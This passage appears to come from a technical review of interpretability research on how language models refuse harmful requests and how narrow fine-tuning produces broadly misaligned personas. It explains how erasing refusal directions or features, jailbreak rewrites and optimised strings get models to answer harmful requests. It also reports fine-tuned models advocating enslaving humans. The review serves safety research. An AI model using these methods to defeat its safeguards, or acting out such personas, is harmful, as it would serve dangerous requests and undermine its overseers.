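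Results can also depend on which layers and transcoders the graph includes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and adversarial prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat. Graph deviation, a measure of how much the two graphs in a pair differed, had a correlation with attack success of +0.210 when the graphs covered layers 0–5 and −0.119 when they covered layers 0–15. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero, so the change of sign mainly shows that the measure was unstable.

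A measure of changes in the strongest paths looked more convincing in the shorter graphs, with a correlation of 0.461 ($p=0.010$). In the longer graphs the correlation fell to 0.213 ($p=0.258$), although the prompts and the model's answers were the same. Wagle and colleagues blame the drop on poor transcoders at layers 3 and 5–10, each of which explained less than 70% of the variation in its MLP's output. However, the two worst, at layers 3 and 5, explained only 21% and 44% and had also affected the shorter graphs, so the stronger correlation is suspect too. Researchers should report reconstruction quality for every layer and check whether a correlation persists when they extend the graph.

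### Circuits made of neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits can be as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same kinds of verb-agreement sentences that Marks and colleagues used, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

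Two changes explain most of the difference from the earlier result. Previous studies usually treated each coordinate of an MLP's final output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced averaged gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication for a given prompt. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten, and it closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

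They also compared ways of scoring links. They started with the 1,000 most important neurons, estimated the effect of each on the later ones, and discarded the weakest links. Estimates of direct effects, which block routes through other MLPs, worked better than estimates of total effects. With about 100,000 links left, the circuit reached a faithfulness of over 80%. But they removed a neuron only when it had no incoming or no outgoing links left, so the score shows that the links help select neurons, not that each link is real.

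In their largest case study, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question from Lindsey's companion paper. Answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers chose 23 of 257 high-scoring neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those Anthropic had found with transcoder features in a different model.

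Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, for instance, the model named another state's capital. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single layer-23 neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

These interventions measured the effect on the answer, not on the later neurons, so they are stronger evidence for what each group does than for how the groups are linked. Suppressing the Dallas neurons while holding the Texas neurons at their normal values would test the step from Dallas to Texas directly.

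## Worked case: refusal of harmful requests

Chat models learn during safety training to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-building instructions. Researchers have more evidence about how features combine in refusal than in any other safety behaviour, but the studies support different arrangements of those features.

### One direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it compared the average residual stream on harmful requests with the average on harmless ones, and found one direction that strongly controlled refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could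 be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence of sufficiency is weaker, because they added the direction to an otherwise intact model. Their results also suggest that other mechanisms support refusal in some models. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but with 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines.

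### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal without disturbing replies to harmless requests. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

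The $b_i$ are perpendicular directions, and any non-negative combination of them should also control refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in small models.

A cone does not establish that there are several mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers. When the team erased a direction perpendicular to the original one, the original became weaker in later layers, and the reverse also happened. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$ examined,

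$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(x^{(\ell)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the normal residual stream and $x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}$ is the stream when the experimenter erases $\mu$ throughout the model. In other words, erasing one direction leaves the presence of the other unchanged.

This condition rules out a chain or a copied signal, because in either case erasing the earlier direction would change the later one. It does not rule out a common cause. It also does not determine how the two directions affect the reply, so the effects of an independent pair could still be additive, redundant or synergistic.

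Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that came close to meeting the condition. Each had a smaller effect than the one before, but a larger effect than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and erasing four had a larger effect than erasing the original direction. Erasing versions of the original direction from several layers did not produce a similar increase, as one would expect if they were copies of one signal. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the gains from the independent directions as additive, but the total can rise without equalling the sum of the individual effects.

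A gradient search can also find directions that ordinary text never activates. To check for this, the team optimised strings of text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 36% of the resulting prompts. Text can therefore affect this direction, but the test does not show that ordinary refusals depend on it.

### Why one direction can cover many features

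The average difference between harmful and harmless requests is itself a mixture of features. If $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in feature $i$'s average activation and $w_i$ is its decoder direction, then

$$r\approx\sum_i \Delta f_i\,w_i$$

Suppose a model has four perpendicular refusal features of equal importance. The direction $r$ points along their sum, and each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with $r$. If all four are active at strength 4, the stream contains $4(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)$, which lies along $r$, so erasing $r$ removes all four.

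If only the first feature is active, erasing $r$ leaves $3w_1-w_2-w_3-w_4$. A later component that adds up the four features receives $3-1-1-1=0$, so it no longer promotes refusal. A component that reads only the first feature still receives 3, so it might still promote refusal. One direction can therefore control many features if they are usually active together, or if later layers respond to their sum.

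Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 11 sets of prompts. Besides harmful requests, these included incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Adding any of these directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. However, both refusal rates were close to their maximum at the reported strengths, which could have hidden differences between the directions.

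Erasing directions separated the kinds of refusal better. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or unsupported, or that treated it as a person. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly. Consistent with this, many kinds of refusal shared a core of SAE features, while other features were specific to particular kinds.

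### From recognising harm to refusing

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and decline it in separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

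In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for a link between the two steps. Attribution alone worked poorly because it estimated effects on the first word of the reply, while a refusal develops over many words. In Gemma, it selected features for creativity and programming syntax. The team therefore considered only features whose directions were similar to the refusal direction, then used attribution to select 20 of them for each prompt.

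Altering these small sets produced harmful answers in both models. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 62.2% to 60.1%, but it fell to 23.2% when the team selected features by their difference in activation. The team selected and tested the sets on the same prompts, so the results do not show that one fixed set would work on new requests. Starting from the refusal direction could also have excluded features that support refusal in another way.

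To separate harm from refusal, the team repeated the search for each of seven categories of harmful request. They labeled a feature a refusal feature if it appeared in all seven categories (7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and a harm feature otherwise. The labels therefore reflect how many categories a feature matters in, not what activates it.

They then set the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do. For comparison, they altered random sets of features, each 100 times as large as the set of harm features.

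| Model | Features altered | Fall in refusal features' activity | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm features | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random features | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm features | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random features | 19% | 0.04 |

Another of their experiments comes close to a mediation test. When they altered the harm features but held the refusal features at their normal values, Llama mostly continued to refuse. Its harm features seem to act largely through its refusal features. Gemma's harm features kept more of their effect, which suggests they also influence the reply by another route. The two experiments used different measures of refusal, so their results cannot show how much of the effect goes through each route.

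The random sets are an imperfect control because the search selected both harm and refusal features for their similarity to the refusal direction. Pushing harm features to negative values subtracts some of that direction from the stream, which could lower the refusal features even if the model does not compute them from the harm features. Control features with the same similarity to the refusal direction but no connection to harm would test this.

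The team also tested unaltered models by comparing successful jailbreaks, which disguised harmful requests, with openly harmful versions of the same requests that the models refused. The disguise lowered the activity of refusal features by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. It lowered the activity of harm features by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so Llama's signal for harm was largely intact when it complied.

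*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found a similar gap in models that save computation by skipping layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 8.3% of prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised and open requests, but a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so for 41.7%. Li and Harris trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. At layer 16, halfway through the model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts received harmful answers after the classifier at layer 20 had identified them as harmful.

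Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer restored refusal in one. Another 170 refusals did not change. Later layers can therefore affect refusal after the classifier can detect harm, but a single layer seldom decides it. The classifier shows only that a layer contains information about harm, and the model may base refusal on different information from the same layer.

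The timing of layer skipping mattered more. When FlexiDepth ran every layer while processing the prompt, the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Running every layer only while generating the reply reduced it to 36.4%. Much of the computation that supports refusal therefore seems to happen before the reply begins. However, skipping a layer removes too much at once to identify the features involved.

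### Features that matter although they are inactive

A chain from harm to refusal could still have backups. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for minimal sets of refusal features in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with features similar to the refusal direction and tested random blocks of five. They kept a block if it changed the probability of "I" enough, then kept only the features that survived in three random runs.

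Removing the selected features made LLaMA give harmful answers to 70% of the prompts and Gemma to 33%. The sets contained 110 different features in LLaMA and 2,538 in Gemma. Of these, 77 in LLaMA and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. When the team removed all the selected features except the inactive ones, harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in LLaMA and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

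Some of these features must therefore have become active. Prakash and colleagues conclude that they are backups that switch on when the experimenter removes other features, much like self-repair among attention heads.

The search itself may have inflated the figures of 77 and 1,656, because one important feature can keep four irrelevant ones in its block and the three-run rule may not remove them all. That would not explain why leaving out the inactive features made a difference. Some features may instead be inactive on the prompt and become active during the reply, which would not require a backup mechanism. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) describes safety features in Gemma-2-2B that behave this way.

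After the team removed LLaMA's active features, 74% of the inactive ones became active on special tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens every text. The marker comes before the request, so features that activate there cannot be responding to harm in the request. They would activate in the same way before a harmless request if the team removed the same features.

Yeo and colleagues excluded the opening marker from their search because its activity is abnormally large and they found it uninformative. Changing the marker's activity can disturb every later token. In LLaMA, removing the features that Prakash and colleagues selected raised the average loss on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, while erasing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Most of the apparent backups in LLaMA are therefore better explained as a side effect of the removal than as redundancy in how the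 model handles harmful requests.

Gemma provides better evidence of redundancy. Its previously inactive features switched on at a range of tokens, and only 16% of this activity was on the opening marker. Increasing their activity on the marker made Gemma refuse some harmless requests, and in one reply it called meditation illegal. The same test on LLaMA produced mostly garbled text. Some of the Gemma features can therefore promote refusal, but this does not show that they replace the features the team removed.

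As a control, the team removed an equal number of random active features, which produced no harmful answers in LLaMA and five in Gemma, so the choice of features mattered. But the team did not report how many inactive features switched on after a random removal, so the control does not settle the question either. A stronger test would leave the opening marker unchanged, compare which features switch on after removing the selected features and after removing random ones, and then remove the newly active features as well.

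To look for further interactions, Prakash and colleagues used a *factorization machine*, which makes a prediction from individual features and pairs:

$$\hat y=w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle\,x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is a feature's activation, $w_i$ is its weight in the prediction, and $v_i$ is a short learned vector. The product $\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$ measures how much the prediction depends on features $i$ and $j$ being active together. The team trained the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then looked for features with vectors similar to those of the features in the minimal sets.

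These interactions concern the type of prompt, not the effect of removing features. Two features could jointly help identify harmful prompts but contribute separately to refusal. The method can therefore find candidates, but it cannot by itself detect redundancy or synergy.

Removing the features found by this search made LLaMA give harmful answers to about 490 prompts (57%), compared with 101 when the features came from a linear classifier. Prakash and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of nonlinear interactions, but the comparison favoured the factorization machine because its search began with features already known to affect refusal.

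They also tested influence more directly by removing the newly found features and measuring those in the minimal sets. In LLaMA, this switched off an average of 12% of the active features and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. In Gemma, it switched off only 3% and did not weaken the others. The LLaMA result suggests strong dependence, but the removals also damage the model more generally, so the result should be compared with the effect of removing random features.

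### Features that other features hold down

A safety feature may also be inactive because other features suppress it. Swain and Dutta studied this possibility in five models, using transcoder features and 86,157 prompts. For each model, they selected 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They defined a feature's *safety criticality* as

$$\mathrm{SC}(f)=\frac{\text{refusals that become harmful answers when } f \text{ is removed}}{\text{refusals tested}}$$

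and measured it on refused prompts where the feature was active. They considered a feature validated if removing it changed at least one refusal.

| Model | Type | Validated features out of 50 | Highest safety criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Base | 47 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base | 50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chat | 50 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Chat | 39 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 42 | 0.54 |

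One changed refusal in as many as 100 trials is a low threshold, especially since pairs of AI judges disagreed on 4–6% of the labels for harmful answers. Many features scored far higher, and a separate search on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, found many of the same features. Even so, the scores need to be compared with those from removing matched random features. This comparison matters most for the two base models, which have had no chat training. One of them, Gemma-2-2B, often "refused" by changing the subject or repeating the prompt.

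High scores for several features would also be hard to reconcile with redundancy. If removing each of two features separately changes 70% of the same set of refusals, at least 40% of the set must depend on both features. That overlap would fit synergy or a chain, but it would also fit a fragile model in which many different changes alter the reply.

To measure suppression, Swain and Dutta used negative attribution edges, which connect a feature to later features whose input it lowers. The total suppression of feature $f$ on prompt $P$ is

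$$\gamma_f(P)=\sum_s |w_{s\to f}|\,\bar a_s(P)$$

where the sum covers the active features $s$ with a sufficiently negative weight $w_{s\to f}$, and $\bar a_s(P)$ is each one's average activation.

The researchers used another language model to rewrite refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the model under test complied. In Qwen3-8B, the average activation of one safety feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9 as its suppression more than tripled. Of the 30 features reported across the three chat models, 20 became less active and 10 became more active. Suppression rose for 19 of the 20 that became less active, but for only 2 of the 10 that became more active.

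Measuring suppression alone can mislead, because a rewritten prompt may also strengthen a feature's positive inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, suppression at least tripled for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt.

The researchers also amplified the suppressing features without changing the prompt. At the highest strength, the safety features' activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. When the researchers instead amplified random active features from the same layers, activity fell by 6% and 5% of refusals became harmful answers. This is good evidence that the suppressors influence the safety features. A mediation test could check whether the suppressors also affect the reply by other routes, as they may.

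Swain and Dutta rank features by multiplying safety criticality by two standardised scores, one for suppression and one for how strongly the residual stream aligns with the feature's encoder. Below-average scores are negative, so two of them give a positive product. Six of the ten highest-ranked features in Gemma-3-4B-IT were below average on both. A feature can therefore rank highly without being strongly suppressed.

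In a final test on Gemma-2-2B, Swain and Dutta took rewritten prompts that had produced harmful answers and reset one safety feature at a time to its value on the original request. The model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases. They suggest that refusal needs several features at once.

However, only three of the ten features had become less active, so the test restored lost activity only for those. Restoring them one at a time brought back refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from lowering a feature back to 1.3 after its activation had risen to 24.3. Restoring the three weakened features together would better test whether refusal depends on their combination.

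## Worked case: misaligned behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

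Strengthening a single feature is enough to induce this misaligned behaviour, but no single feature has been shown to be necessary for it. Whether several features interact is largely untested.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight domains, including health and car maintenance. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer to measure each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts unrelated to the training data. They then ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models.

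They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of these, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of replies were incoherent. They then chose the ten features with the strongest effects at that limit for the final list.

The most powerful of the ten features had only the tenth-largest increase in activation. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o reply like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Adding it also helped the original model predict the wrong advice in the training data. Fine-tuning may strengthen the feature because playing a bad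 character helps the model predict bad advice, and the character may then appear in replies on other topics.

Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or understatement, and three to fiction or first-person narrative. Steering with these features can also increase or decrease misalignment, but they produce different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the satire features did cause factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature.

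No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. This suggests that several features contribute, although Wang and colleagues say they do not know how the features interact. The ten features may act as fewer than ten separate influences, because four of the sarcasm-related features have similar decoder directions, so steering with one partly steers with the others.

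### A different top feature

OpenAI's later attribution method ranks features by their estimated effect on the model's replies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied it to 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information. The top feature had a different label, "provocative", and was most active on heated political argument. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, more than any other feature they tested.

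The same feature ranked first in their other case study, in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Adding the feature raised this behaviour by 40 points, so one feature can promote two behaviours that seem to have little in common.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say whether the provocative feature is the same as the earlier toxic persona feature. The texts that activate the two look different, but labels are unreliable. If both features come from the same layer of the same model, comparing their decoder directions would help show whether they are the same.

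### One feature can be enough

The best evidence that a single feature can induce misaligned behaviour comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, identified the features whose activation had changed most, and chose among these by their labels. They then took models fine-tuned on good advice and steered them with one feature at a time, counting a result only if at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

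| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

In three of the four models, steering a single feature produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Steering random features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so steering alone does not explain the result. A 2025 replication of OpenAI's work, which used the same Llama and Qwen models, also found three of the four effective Llama features and one of the Qwen features. The replication found features for evil personas, psychological manipulation, cruelty and sarcasm. Many of them also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though less so than after bad advice.

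Steering uses artificially high strengths, and the smaller increases that training produces may not be enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, although the misalignment score was still zero. When they retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activation stayed above its original level. Broad misalignment must therefore require either a larger increase in this feature or other changes as well.

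A very small change to the model's weights can also produce the behaviour. A *rank-1 adapter* adds the product of two learned vectors to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter measures how much of direction $a$ is in the input $x$ and writes a proportional amount of direction $b$. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues, in concurrent work, reproduced emergent misalignment with adapters this small, applied to a single matrix. Each adapter writes only one direction, but many features in later layers can respond to it, so a small change to the weights is compatible with a network of features in those layers.

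The same summary describes a study by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a single direction by averaging the difference in activity between misaligned and aligned replies. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many differently trained models more aligned. Like the refusal direction, an average of this kind can combine several features. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, and in a model with several rank-1 adapters, they saw signs that different adapters specialised in different kinds.

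### Why suppression does not establish necessity

Most experiments that suppress misalignment subtract a fixed multiple of a feature's direction at every token, which can do much more than remove the feature. Suppose four perpendicular persona features each add 3 to a signal that a later layer reads, for a total of 12. Removing one feature leaves 9, but subtracting 12 along its direction leaves 0, even though the other three features are unchanged.

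Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that induced the most misalignment was not always the best way to suppress it. In Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest inducer did not consistently reduce misalignment across the three kinds of advice, while subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced it to about 1% for all three.

Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Since such different features can almost eliminate the behaviour, suppressing it with one of them does not show that it depended on that feature.

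Removing a direction has a smaller effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied Qwen2.5 models and defined the persona direction as the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned replies. Removing it from a model trained on overtly harmful data reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, so the direction was partly responsible, but about half of the behaviour did not depend on it. Their comparisons between models and training sets suggest that the persona is a partly shared subspace with several directions.

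### Removing several features together

In the 2025 replication, the researchers set ten misalignment-related features to zero at the same time, at one layer of each model, and generated 64 replies to each of eight questions. Misalignment fell significantly and the replies stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained, so the ten features contribute to the behaviour but do not account for all of it. The researchers did not compare this result with the effects of removing each feature alone, so it could reflect additive contributions, redundancy or one dominant feature.

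Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a group of directions at two times. Nadaf found these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning by having the model read the same reply after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the model's activity between the two conditions formed a small subspace that was similar across four unrelated topics.

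| Change to the model | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at the highest strength that kept replies coherent | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. The subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to develop in this model, but the finished model may be able to produce much of it without the subspace, or the later removal may have been less effective. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf tested the subspace as a whole, so the results do not show how its directions combine.

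Removing a direction during training is also different from steering against it. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions did not cause an increase. According to Nadaf, they explain the rise by saying that steering pushes the persona signal below zero, and training can then counteract that push.

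### Other features can take over during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked with a set of individual SAE features. They chose 20 from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using steering tests that measured how well each could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty for changing these features in the harmful direction:

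$$\mathcal L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is feature $k$'s activation in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens, and $K^-$ those it weakens. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in its harmful direction.

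Across six kinds of harmful training data, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and choosing the 20 with the largest changes in activation helped only partly. Misalignment fell further as the researchers penalised more features, which is consistent with the features contributing separately but also with redundancy among them.

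With longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty. It disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the fine-tuned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token. The signal must therefore have reached layer 20 by a route that the penalty did not cover. A second search found other features in that layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower.

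The new features can evidently play a similar role to the original 20. They may have developed this role over the many training steps, so they were not necessarily backups already. To test for redundancy in a finished model, researchers would have to remove each set separately and then both together, without further training.

None of these experiments compared removing persona features one at a time with removing the same features together, so none measured an interaction. They also provide little evidence about coordination across layers. OpenAI's ten features came from GPT-4o's middle layer, the replication removed features from one layer of each model, and BLOCK-EM penalised a single layer. Features in the same layer cannot influence one another while the model processes a given token, but they can combine their effects in later layers or influence one another through the words the model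 has already written. Vetter and colleagues tested features from more than one layer in each model, but they steered with each feature separately and found effective ones only in the middle layers.
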